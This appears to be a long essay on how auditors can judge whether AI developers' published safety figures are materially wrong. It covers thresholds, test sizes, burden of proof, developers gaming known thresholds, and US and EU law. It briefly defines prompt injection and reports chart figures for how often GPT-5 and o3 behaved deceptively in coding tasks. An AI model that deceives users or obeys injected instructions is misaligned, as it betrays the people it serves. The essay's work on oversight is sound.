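AI researchers increasingly use equivalence tests, but their thresholds vary widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 pp to compare eight top-scoring models, because those models were 30 to 48 pp away from the next group. It repeats the tests at 3 and 7 pp to show how much the results depend on the threshold. The translation study uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 10 pp in advance to compare how well models solve the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean.

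These thresholds suited their original purposes, but none would work well for a failure rate. Under a threshold of 10 percentage points, a model with a reported failure rate of 2% could fail almost 12% of the time and still be within tolerance. A threshold based on the spread of scores also has little to do with what readers would care about. Repeating a test at stricter and looser thresholds is useful, provided the auditor named the main threshold beforehand.

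An auditor who hasn't set a threshold can always find one that the result would pass, which in the running example is anything above 2.7 pp. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this problem. Because its limits come from the data, it claims only to rule out larger effects, not to show equivalence, and it calls a result inconclusive when the limit is too wide to be useful. An auditor could similarly report that the data rule out a gap above 2.7 pp and let readers judge whether that is small enough for their needs.

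Declaring a threshold in advance is still unusual. Singh examined 16 claims about compressed models and found none for which the developers had stated beforehand how large a difference they would accept. Ten of the claims used only words, such as "negligible" or "matches", and the only number given in the other six was the measured result.

Singh also applied a 2 pp threshold to 1,707 pairs of published results for compressed and original models. About 71% of the pairs were neither significantly different nor demonstrably equivalent, so in most cases the developer had too little data to tell whether compression had changed the score by a meaningful amount. By subtraction, 11 pairs were both significantly different and equivalent, meaning the change was real but smaller than 2 pp.

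A missing threshold is a problem even when the claim is true, because outsiders can't tell what would have counted against it. Singh doesn't call any of the 16 claims false, and the 16 aren't a representative sample of the field.

### How many requests a test needs

To avoid unresolved results, the auditor can work out the size of the test beforehand. Singh gives this formula for the number of items:

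$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference for one item. If both sides use fresh requests and have the same failure rate $p$, then $s = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$. The first $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The second $z$ depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it will clear an accurate report, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

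To clear the report, the auditor has to measure a gap at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap will fall below +0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of clearing the report in that case, the threshold therefore has to be about 2.49 standard errors above zero. The auditor can achieve this by increasing $n$, which shrinks the standard error.

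But 0.84 is correct only for a one-sided test. In a two-sided test with no true gap, an accurate report can fail because the measured gap is too high or too low. A power of 80% leaves a 20% chance of failure, or 10% in each direction, so the corresponding value is 1.28. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience study, splits the chance of failure this way.

Singh's tables are for two-sided tests but use 0.84, so the actual power is 60% instead of 80%. Each figure has to rise by about 39%, so the 2,164 items Singh recommends for MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, would become about 3,000.

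The correction also affects one of Singh's findings. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, only one fell short of the required size at 2 pp. The paper on GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 items when 2,010 were required. Singh treated this shortfall as uncertain because the requirement could be anything from 1,364 to 4,328 items under plausible assumptions about how many answers compression changes. With 1.28, the lower figure becomes about 1,890, so the GPTQ test is at least slightly too small across the whole range.

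These are the numbers of requests that each side needs for a power of 80% when both true failure rates are 2%:

| Threshold | Only overstated safety matters | Errors in both directions matter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pp | 270 | 370 |
| 1 pp | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| 0.25 pp | 39,000 | 54,000 |
| 0.05 pp | 970,000 | 1.3 million |

Halving the threshold quadruples the number of requests. Most auditors can afford the requests needed to test the mild category's threshold of 1 pp, but the severe category's threshold of 0.05 pp requires 400 times as many. A person may also have to read the replies that the judge model classifies with low confidence.

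The figures are minimums because they apply only if the report is perfectly accurate. With a tolerance of 1 pp, each side would need about 11,000 requests to show that a true gap of 0.5 pp is within the tolerance, and about 13,000 to show that a true gap of 1.5 pp exceeds it.

An auditor can't always make up for a small test by the developer. In the running example, the developer's 1,000 requests alone contribute a standard error of 0.44 pp. Even if the auditor sent an unlimited number of requests and still found 3.5%, the lower bound would be only 0.77 pp, so a threshold of 1 pp would remain unresolved. To resolve it, either the developer has to test more requests, or the auditor has to treat 2.0% as an exact claim and test the model against it, which would take about 8,400 requests if the true rate is 3.5%.

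### Using the same requests

Rerunning the developer's own requests usually makes the test more precise. The auditor compares the results request by request, and only those that changed add to the uncertainty. If $b$ requests failed only in the rerun and $c$ failed only in the developer's run, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that in the running example 18 requests failed both times, 17 failed only in the rerun and 2 failed only in the developer's run. The totals are still 35 and 20, but the standard error is 0.43 pp instead of 0.73 pp. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired results, treats each of the 19 requests whose result changed as a coin toss and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2. The p-value is 0.0007, compared with 0.04 before.

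That is much stronger evidence of a real difference. But the bounds are now 0.8 and 2.2 pp, so the gap could still be above or below 1 pp. A very small p-value shows only that the true gap is unlikely to be zero.

To plan a paired test, the auditor replaces $s$ with $\sqrt{p_d}$, where $p_d$ is the share of items whose outcome changes. For the benchmarks Singh studied, pairing cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. A benchmark's difficulty doesn't determine how much pairing helps. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but compression typically changed only 4.8% of its outcomes, compared with 14.0% for MMLU, so GPQA needed about a third as many items.

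Pairing won't necessarily save as much on safety tests. At a failure rate of 2%, $s^2$ is 3.9% for fresh requests, so pairing halves the number of requests needed if about 2% of outcomes change and saves nothing if 3.9% do. An erratic judge or an agent that behaves differently on each run could easily push $p_d$ that high. The auditor can measure $p_d$ with a small pilot before deciding whether to pair.

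When the developer's claim concerns only its fixed set of requests, repeated runs can replace new requests. In the earlier example of a model with ten wavering prompts among 1,000, the standard error of the gap was 0.22 pp with one run on each side, which is small enough to test a threshold of 1 pp. For a threshold of 0.05 pp, each side would need about 124 runs, or 124,000 replies, compared with 1.2 million new requests.

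### When there are no failures

For a very safe model there is a much cheaper test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in 6,000 requests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

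The gap is the rerun's true failure rate minus the developer's, so it can't be larger than the rerun's rate. If that rate is below 0.05%, the gap is below 0.05 pp, whatever the developer reported and however few requests it used. The auditor can therefore meet the severe category's threshold with 6,000 requests of its own instead of 970,000 on each side. It needs far fewer because the random variation that hides a change of 0.05 pp at a failure rate near 2% almost disappears when the rate is near zero.

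The method works only if the model almost never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, would still have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 6,000 requests. The auditor can instead allow one failure in 9,500 requests or two in 12,600, which give the same 95% bound, but it has to choose the rule in advance.

Six thousand rewordings of 50 ideas are closer to 50 independent requests. If none of those 50 succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the success rate. That limit applies only to the kind of requests tested, so someone who keeps trying new attacks may still succeed.

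### Who bears the burden of proof

When the results don't establish whether a gap exceeds the threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. With small tests, this happens in most cases. Suppose the developer and the auditor each send 1,000 fresh requests and the threshold is 1 percentage point. If the auditor must prove that the gap is material, it will succeed only 17% of the time when the true failure rates are 2.0% and 3.5%. If the developer must prove that the gap is within tolerance, an accurate report of a 2% failure rate will pass only 48% of the time.

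Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare choosing a test's starting hypothesis to choosing a legal presumption. The auditor presumes the hypothesis is true, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. If auditors presume that the software complies, employers have a reason to release as little data as possible, because too little data can't overturn the presumption. If auditors presume that it doesn't comply, employers would want them to have plenty of data. Cen and Alur don't recommend one presumption for every case.

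An AI developer has the same incentives. If unresolved results count against it, it will want to pay for a larger rerun and run a larger test itself.

Chemical regulation shows that a regulator with the burden of proving harm may rarely be able to act. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* (2009) reports that American law required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove, among other conditions, that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk. Since 1976 the agency had partly regulated only five chemicals or classes of chemicals under its formal rule-making powers. It spent ten years preparing a rule on asbestos, and a court then overturned most of the important parts. *REACH* explains that the European Union's newer system puts the burden on industry, and companies can't sell a substance there without registering it. The contrast doesn't show that the European presumption is right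 for every product, and the American agency also had to meet strict conditions on costs.

People make the same argument about genetically modified crops. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* notes that some people call an equivalence test a "proof of safety", and identifies an advantage in making anyone who wants to show safety responsible for large, careful experiments.

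If developers bore the burden of proof, many accurate reports would fail, and small companies are least able to afford very large tests. It seems reasonable to put the burden on developers in severe categories, where wrongly clearing a result does the most harm, and to presume that reports are accurate in mild ones.

For categories in between, the auditor could copy the approach of the European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*. In its more realistic studies, the starting presumption is that a pesticide does harm, because earlier tests have failed to rule it out. The auditor could likewise presume that a report is accurate until a first rerun finds a significant gap, and then require the developer to show that the true gap is below the threshold. In the running example, the p-value of 0.04 would shift the burden of proof to the developer. The second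 stage should use new requests, because a gap that was large partly by chance in the first stage would otherwise count twice.

### Testing many results at once

If an auditor runs 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level on accurate results, there is a 64% probability that at least one will be significant by chance. A developer that disliked the result of a rerun could reasonably ask how many other reruns the auditor had tried.

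A materiality threshold protects against false findings if it is large compared with the noise. With a threshold of 1 percentage point, 1,000 requests on each side and a true failure rate of 2%, an auditor would wrongly find a material discrepancy in an accurate result about once in 1,700 tests. A threshold of 0.05 points gives almost no protection, and an auditor testing 20 accurate results would have a 58% chance of at least one false finding.

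The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. With just two tests in the running example, each would have an error rate of 2.5%, the lower bound would fall from 0.3 to 0.07 pp, and the gap would no longer be demonstrably above 0.25 pp. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of findings that are false. It suits an auditor screening a long list of results to choose which to investigate further.

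If the auditor clears a whole report only when every result passes its own equivalence test, the error rate stays at or below 5% without any correction. If one result has a material gap, its own test will pass at most 5% of the time, and the chance that all the tests pass can't be higher than that. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives this reason for the two halves of a two-sided test, and it holds for any number of tests.

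Requiring every result to pass reduces the test's power. If ten accurate results each have an 80% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. Raising the chance that all ten pass to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many requests per test. If the auditor clears results one by one instead of the whole report, the chance of wrongly clearing a material gap can grow with the number of results. With three material gaps exactly at their thresholds, the chance of clearing at least one is 14%.

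Testing the same result repeatedly causes a similar problem. An auditor who gets an unresolved result may add more requests and test again, possibly until it passes. Two tests at 5% each can raise the chance of a wrong clearance to as much as 10%. Using 2.5% for each test keeps that chance to at most 5%, provided the auditor sets the number of tests in advance. Cen and Alur warn that this is harder over a series of audits, when the number of audits isn't known in advance and the results of one may determine whether there is another.

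## Reaching a verdict, reporting it and correcting the record

The running example ended unresolved because the true gap could have been above or below 1 percentage point. Suppose the developer and the auditor each send 20,000 new requests. The developer finds 400 failures (2.0%) and the auditor finds 500 (2.5%). The auditor could judge this gap with a percentage rule, a harm-based threshold or a significance test, but the three don't all give the same answer.

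### Three discrepancies and three methods

The 0.5 percentage point (pp) gap is material under the 5% rule, which sets the threshold at 0.1 pp for a reported rate of 2.0%. At 200,000 attempts a year and one unit of harm per failure, the gap adds 1,000 units of harm a year. Readers would accept 2,000, which corresponds to a gap of 1 pp, so the gap is below the harm threshold. It is highly statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.15 pp.

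The next case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to try to make an AI agent obey them instead of its user. The developer reports that 20 of 2,000 attacks succeeded (1.0%), and the auditor finds 26 of 2,000 (1.3%). Suppose agents meet 400,000 such attacks a year and each success does 5 units of harm. With the same limit of 2,000 units, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points, and a true gap of 0.3 percentage points would add 6,000 units of harm a year.

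In the last case, a company adds stronger safeguards to any model that scores 80 or more on a biology test. It reports an average of 79 over ten runs, and the auditor gets 82 over ten runs on the same questions. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is 0.9 points. Answering a biology question causes no harm in itself, so the auditor replaces the harm threshold with the 1-point distance between the reported score and the company's cutoff.

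| | Mild content | Prompt injection | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79 |
| Rerun | 2.5% | 1.3% | 82 |
| Gap | 0.5 pp | 0.3 pp | 3 points |
| 5% of the reported result | 0.1 pp: material | 0.05 pp: material | 3.95 points: not material |
| Harm or decision threshold | 1 pp: not material | 0.1 pp: material | 1 point: material |
| Significance test | p < 0.001: significant | p = 0.37: not significant | p < 0.001: significant |
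| Bounds for the true gap | 0.26 to 0.74 pp | −0.25 to 0.85 pp | 1.5 to 4.5 points |
| Bounds against the harm or decision threshold | Within tolerance | Unresolved | Material |

I chose these numbers to make the methods disagree, so the table can't show how often they would in practice.

A majority vote among the three methods would classify every gap as material, including the mild one, which is almost certainly too small to matter to the intended readers. The 5% rule is too strict for low failure rates and too loose for a score of 79, because the size of the base is unrelated to the consequences of a gap. The significance test does not flag the prompt-injection result, but it would have detected a true gap of 0.3 percentage points only about 14% of the time.

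Comparing the measured gap directly with the harm threshold ignores noise, so only the last row accounts for both noise and consequences.

### An order for combining them

An auditor could combine the methods like this:

1. Before the rerun, it records who will use each result, the settings, the error rate and the threshold. The threshold is the harm threshold or the distance to a line that would change a decision, whichever is smaller. If neither exists, a percentage of the failure rate can serve as a placeholder, labelled as one.
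2. After the rerun, it reconciles the settings and separates out any part of the gap with a known cause.
3. It compares the bounds for the remaining gap with the threshold.
4. It reads the individual failures and looks for patterns across the results. This step can make a small gap material, but it can't excuse a gap that step 3 found material.

Step 4 has this restriction because company managers have come up with many reasons why large accounting errors didn't matter. A developer with a good explanation for a gap can give it in step 2, where the auditor can test it.

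*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes similar requirements for claims about what agents do. A claim is auditable only if someone has specified, before any verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. If a required record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable" and the auditor names the record.

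Zhao's main example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email without valid approval contradicts that claim, so testing it requires no threshold. Similarly, one counterexample would contradict a developer's claim that its model "never" gives nerve-agent instructions. Materiality thresholds apply to rates. Zhao expressly leaves materiality aside.

The order depends heavily on the estimates behind the harm threshold. If $N \times h$ for mild content were ten times higher, the threshold would be 0.1 pp and the gap in the same data would be material. The bounds account only for chance. The order also assumes that the company's cutoff of 80 marks a real change in risk, that the test resembles real use, and that the auditor can get the developer's settings.

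### Ten small gaps in the same direction

Suppose a report has ten failure rates, and the auditor finds each one 0.4 pp higher than reported, with a standard error of 0.5 pp on each gap. No single gap is statistically significant or demonstrably above a threshold of 1 pp. But the average gap is 0.4 pp, and its standard error is 0.16 pp if the errors are independent. If there were no true difference, the chance of an average that far from zero would be about 1%.

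A sign test is simpler. It counts how many gaps favour the developer and ignores their size, so it works even when the results have different units. By chance, all ten out of ten gaps would favour the developer about 0.1% of the time, nine or more about 1% of the time and eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so eight out of ten is weak evidence.

A stricter judge model would produce the same pattern, so the auditor should score both sets of replies with one judge before calculating anything.

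If the pattern survives, one possible cause is that the developer ran each test several times and published the best result. Suppose it ran five tests of 1,000 requests on a model with a true failure rate of 2.0%. The lowest of the five results would average about 1.5%. A single rerun, reported without selection, would exceed that lowest result about five times in six, so the chance of all ten reruns exceeding the published results would rise from 0.1% to 16%. The report would be misleading even though every published number came from a real run.

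Errors in opposite directions should not be treated as cancelling out. The SEC's staff rejected that argument for company accounts, and it is weaker still when the harms differ. Suppose that, in the expected-harm example, a developer overstates its mild failure rate by 1.5 pp and understates its severe one by 0.1 pp. It can say that its errors make the model look 1.4 pp more dangerous than it is, but it has overstated mild harm by 3,000 units and understated severe harm by 4,000. The severe gap is also twice its threshold, and learning that the model refuses spam more often than reported doesn't help a reader who is worried about weapons.

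If the gaps tend to fall in the same direction, the auditor should report that tendency and its size, even if every gap is within tolerance. The auditor should leave judgments about intent to whoever has the evidence to make them.

### Gaming a known threshold

A developer that knows the threshold is 1 pp can subtract 0.9 pp from an actual failure rate of 2.9% and publish 2.0%. If the developer's evaluation and the auditor's rerun each used 20,000 requests, the auditor would find the gap material about 1% of the time, clear it about 16% of the time and leave it unresolved the other 83%. The understated rate would therefore nearly always pass if unresolved results are accepted, but would usually fail if the developer had to show that the gap is within tolerance.

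Developers have an incentive to use the same trick with capability lines. The company with the line of 80 would save itself trouble by reporting 79. An auditor can check whether a developer's scores cluster just below its own lines, but most developers have released too few models for this to prove much.

Publishing the best of several runs is harder for an outsider to catch. The obvious remedy is for the developer to log every run when it starts, including any it later abandons, and give the auditor the log. The published figure should be the average of the completed runs or the result of a run the developer chose beforehand.

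If the developer chooses which results are rerun, or knows in advance, it can be careful with those and careless with the rest. Suppose 3 of 40 results are materially wrong. An auditor who reruns 10 at random has a 59% chance of including at least one of them, and one who reruns 20 has an 88% chance. Targeting suspicious results finds more errors than random selection if the auditor's suspicions are good, so it makes sense to do some of each. The auditor also has to report every rerun, because otherwise it could run 20 and publish only the one that embarrasses the developer.

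I think the thresholds should be public. Keeping them secret would make tuning harder, but readers couldn't tell what "within tolerance" meant, and a developer couldn't work out how many requests its own test needed. The thresholds are also unlikely to stay secret through several audits of the same company. It seems better to publish them and keep the new test items and the random selection secret until the developer has published its results. Auditors of listed companies in the UK already disclose their materiality figure in the audit report, after the work is done.

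### Who should set the threshold

A developer has an interest in a loose threshold, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has the same interest, though a weaker one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would help keep the verdict impartial, but they don't address who decides how large a discrepancy must be to count as material.

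Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving a team from METR access like an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

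A regulator or a standards body with public representation should set $T$, the tolerable amount of unreported harm, because this is a judgement on behalf of the people who bear the harm. The developer knows how many people use the model and which results its release decision depended on, so it should supply that information. The auditor can then use $T$ and the developer's information to set a threshold for each test, and should publish its reasoning when the developer disputes an estimate.

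No such body exists yet. Until one does, an auditor can write thresholds into its contract before seeing the results. This is a poor substitute because two auditors may choose different thresholds, but it prevents either party to the contract from choosing one after seeing the results.

### After a material finding

In the biology case, for example, the auditor should first send the developer its outputs, settings and scoring, and allow a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, for a reply. The developer may find a mistake in the rerun. If the two sides still disagree, they can run the test again together, with settings agreed in writing and a limit on the number of further runs. Without the limit, the developer could keep asking for runs until one scored 79.

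The release decision can't always wait for the extra runs. The company's policy calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 80, and the lower bound on the auditor's score alone is about 81. If the model is already public, adding the safeguards during the dispute would cause some inconvenience, but leaving them off could do much more harm. If the dispute were over a mild-content rate, the developer could reasonably leave the model as it is until the runs are finished.

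Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that independence matters most when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the scope, and the evaluator must be able to stand by its evidence. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict requirements for assessors, but her point is hard to dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Printing a short statement from each side next to the corrected number would meet that request.

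A corrected report should give the old figure, the new one, the cause of the error and the conclusions that change. If the confusion arose because the original left out context that an audit card would include, the corrected report should add it. The developer should keep the original version available, because someone may have relied on it. It should also notify customers directly if the error could affect them, since a deployer who planned for 200 harmful replies a month is unlikely to recheck the system card.

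Finally, somebody has to reopen the decision that depended on the number. The people who approved the release should record whether they would have approved it with the corrected result. If they would have, they should explain why the line of 80 didn't apply.

An unresolved result needs a response too. In the prompt-injection case, an honest report would state that the developer measured 1.0%, the auditor measured 1.3%, and the tests were too small to show whether the true gap exceeds 0.1 percentage points. If those are the true rates, each side would need to run about 35,000 attacks to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds that threshold.

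### Two kinds of correction

Developers do correct their safety figures, though seldom in response to an outside rerun. For example, OpenAI's livestream launching GPT-5 in August 2025 included a chart of how often models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. It gave GPT-5 a rate of 50.0% and the older o3 a rate of 47.4%, yet GPT-5's bar was shorter. The Verge noticed the mismatch and pointed out that OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the error a "mega chart screwup".

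The error was 33.5 percentage points, and it made the model look more dangerous than it was. It was material by any test because it reversed the comparison between the two models. It was harmless in practice because the right number was already public and anyone could see that the bars were wrong. Nobody needed to rerun anything. A smaller error, such as a chart showing 14.5% instead of 16.5%, would probably have gone unnoticed.

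Anthropic's rescoring of its virology exam is closer to the cases an auditor would handle. Outsiders learned of the changed scores only because Anthropic chose to include them in a later system card. With a threshold fixed in advance, readers could have checked whether the changes were meaningful.

### "Materially false or misleading" in state law

California's *SB 53* (2025) prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety framework.

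An exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and a developer has to meet both conditions. A developer that acted in good faith but published a failure rate without checking a grader it had reason to doubt might fail the second. A developer that repeats a number after an auditor has shown it to be wrong would have difficulty arguing that the repetition was reasonable.

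Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too.

The Act doesn't define "materially", although it also uses the word in its definition of catastrophic risk. A court might adapt the reasonable investor standard from *TSC Industries* by substituting a reasonable reader, but it doesn't have to.

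The definition of catastrophic risk also limits which discrepancies count under this law, so a developer could misstate most of the numbers in a system card without breaking it. The definition plausibly covers the biology score, because it includes expert-level help with biological weapons. It almost certainly doesn't cover the mild-content rate, and it would cover a prompt-injection rate only if that rate bore on something like an autonomous cyberattack.

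SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, which auditors may find useful. The law sets out no procedure for correcting a published transparency report, although developers may amend the separate reports they file about safety incidents.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the changes made to address opponents' concerns included adding the good-faith exception, dropping a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

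The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same prohibition and exception, and it also does not define "materially". Its penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act's section on rulemaking authority might let New York define the term without another vote.

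### The EU's Code of Practice

In the EU, AI companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following the Code of Practice, or they can show compliance in another way. The European Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for instance because the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

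This comes closer than the American laws to a duty to correct. A rerun that put the biology model at 82 would very likely trigger an update, because the case for releasing the model without stronger safeguards rested on the score being below 80. A mild-content gap of 0.5 pp very likely wouldn't. The Code's test is, in effect, whether a decision still stands. That is sensible, but the Code gives no figure for "materially" and leaves the company to make the first judgement.

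### Workado's 98%

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, Workado claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of text, but the underlying model was trained to work well only on academic writing.

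The final order, issued in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and notify customers, but it imposes no fine.

A gap of 45 points is material under any threshold, so the case does not help set one, but it does show how a regulator treats differences of method. A tool may well be 98% accurate on essays and 53% accurate on everything else. The regulator looked at the accuracy that customers would have assumed from the advertisement, and the same approach is the best way to judge an undisclosed choice in a safety test.

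Unlike the state legislatures, the FTC has a working definition of materiality. Its 1983 policy statement on deception treats a claim as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. It presumes that express claims are material, so a company that advertises a number would struggle to argue that the number didn't matter to consumers. The Supreme Court was less strict with companies in *Basic*, holding that a false statement isn't material merely because the company made it. A failure rate on page 140 of a system card resembles an advertisement less than a number on a sales page does, and it is unclear which approach a court would apply to it.

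### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models with internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

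The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they also committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. Each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by that date. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

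Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. None of these accounts mentions a definition of materiality either. The auditors assess only whether the controls work, which need not include rerunning any published tests.

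The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they set a common threshold, the companies whose results it applies to will have written it. An auditor hired by 31 December could avoid waiting for a common threshold by putting in its contract the right to choose which results to rerun, the threshold for each one, and the right to publish the difference between the reported and rerun results.
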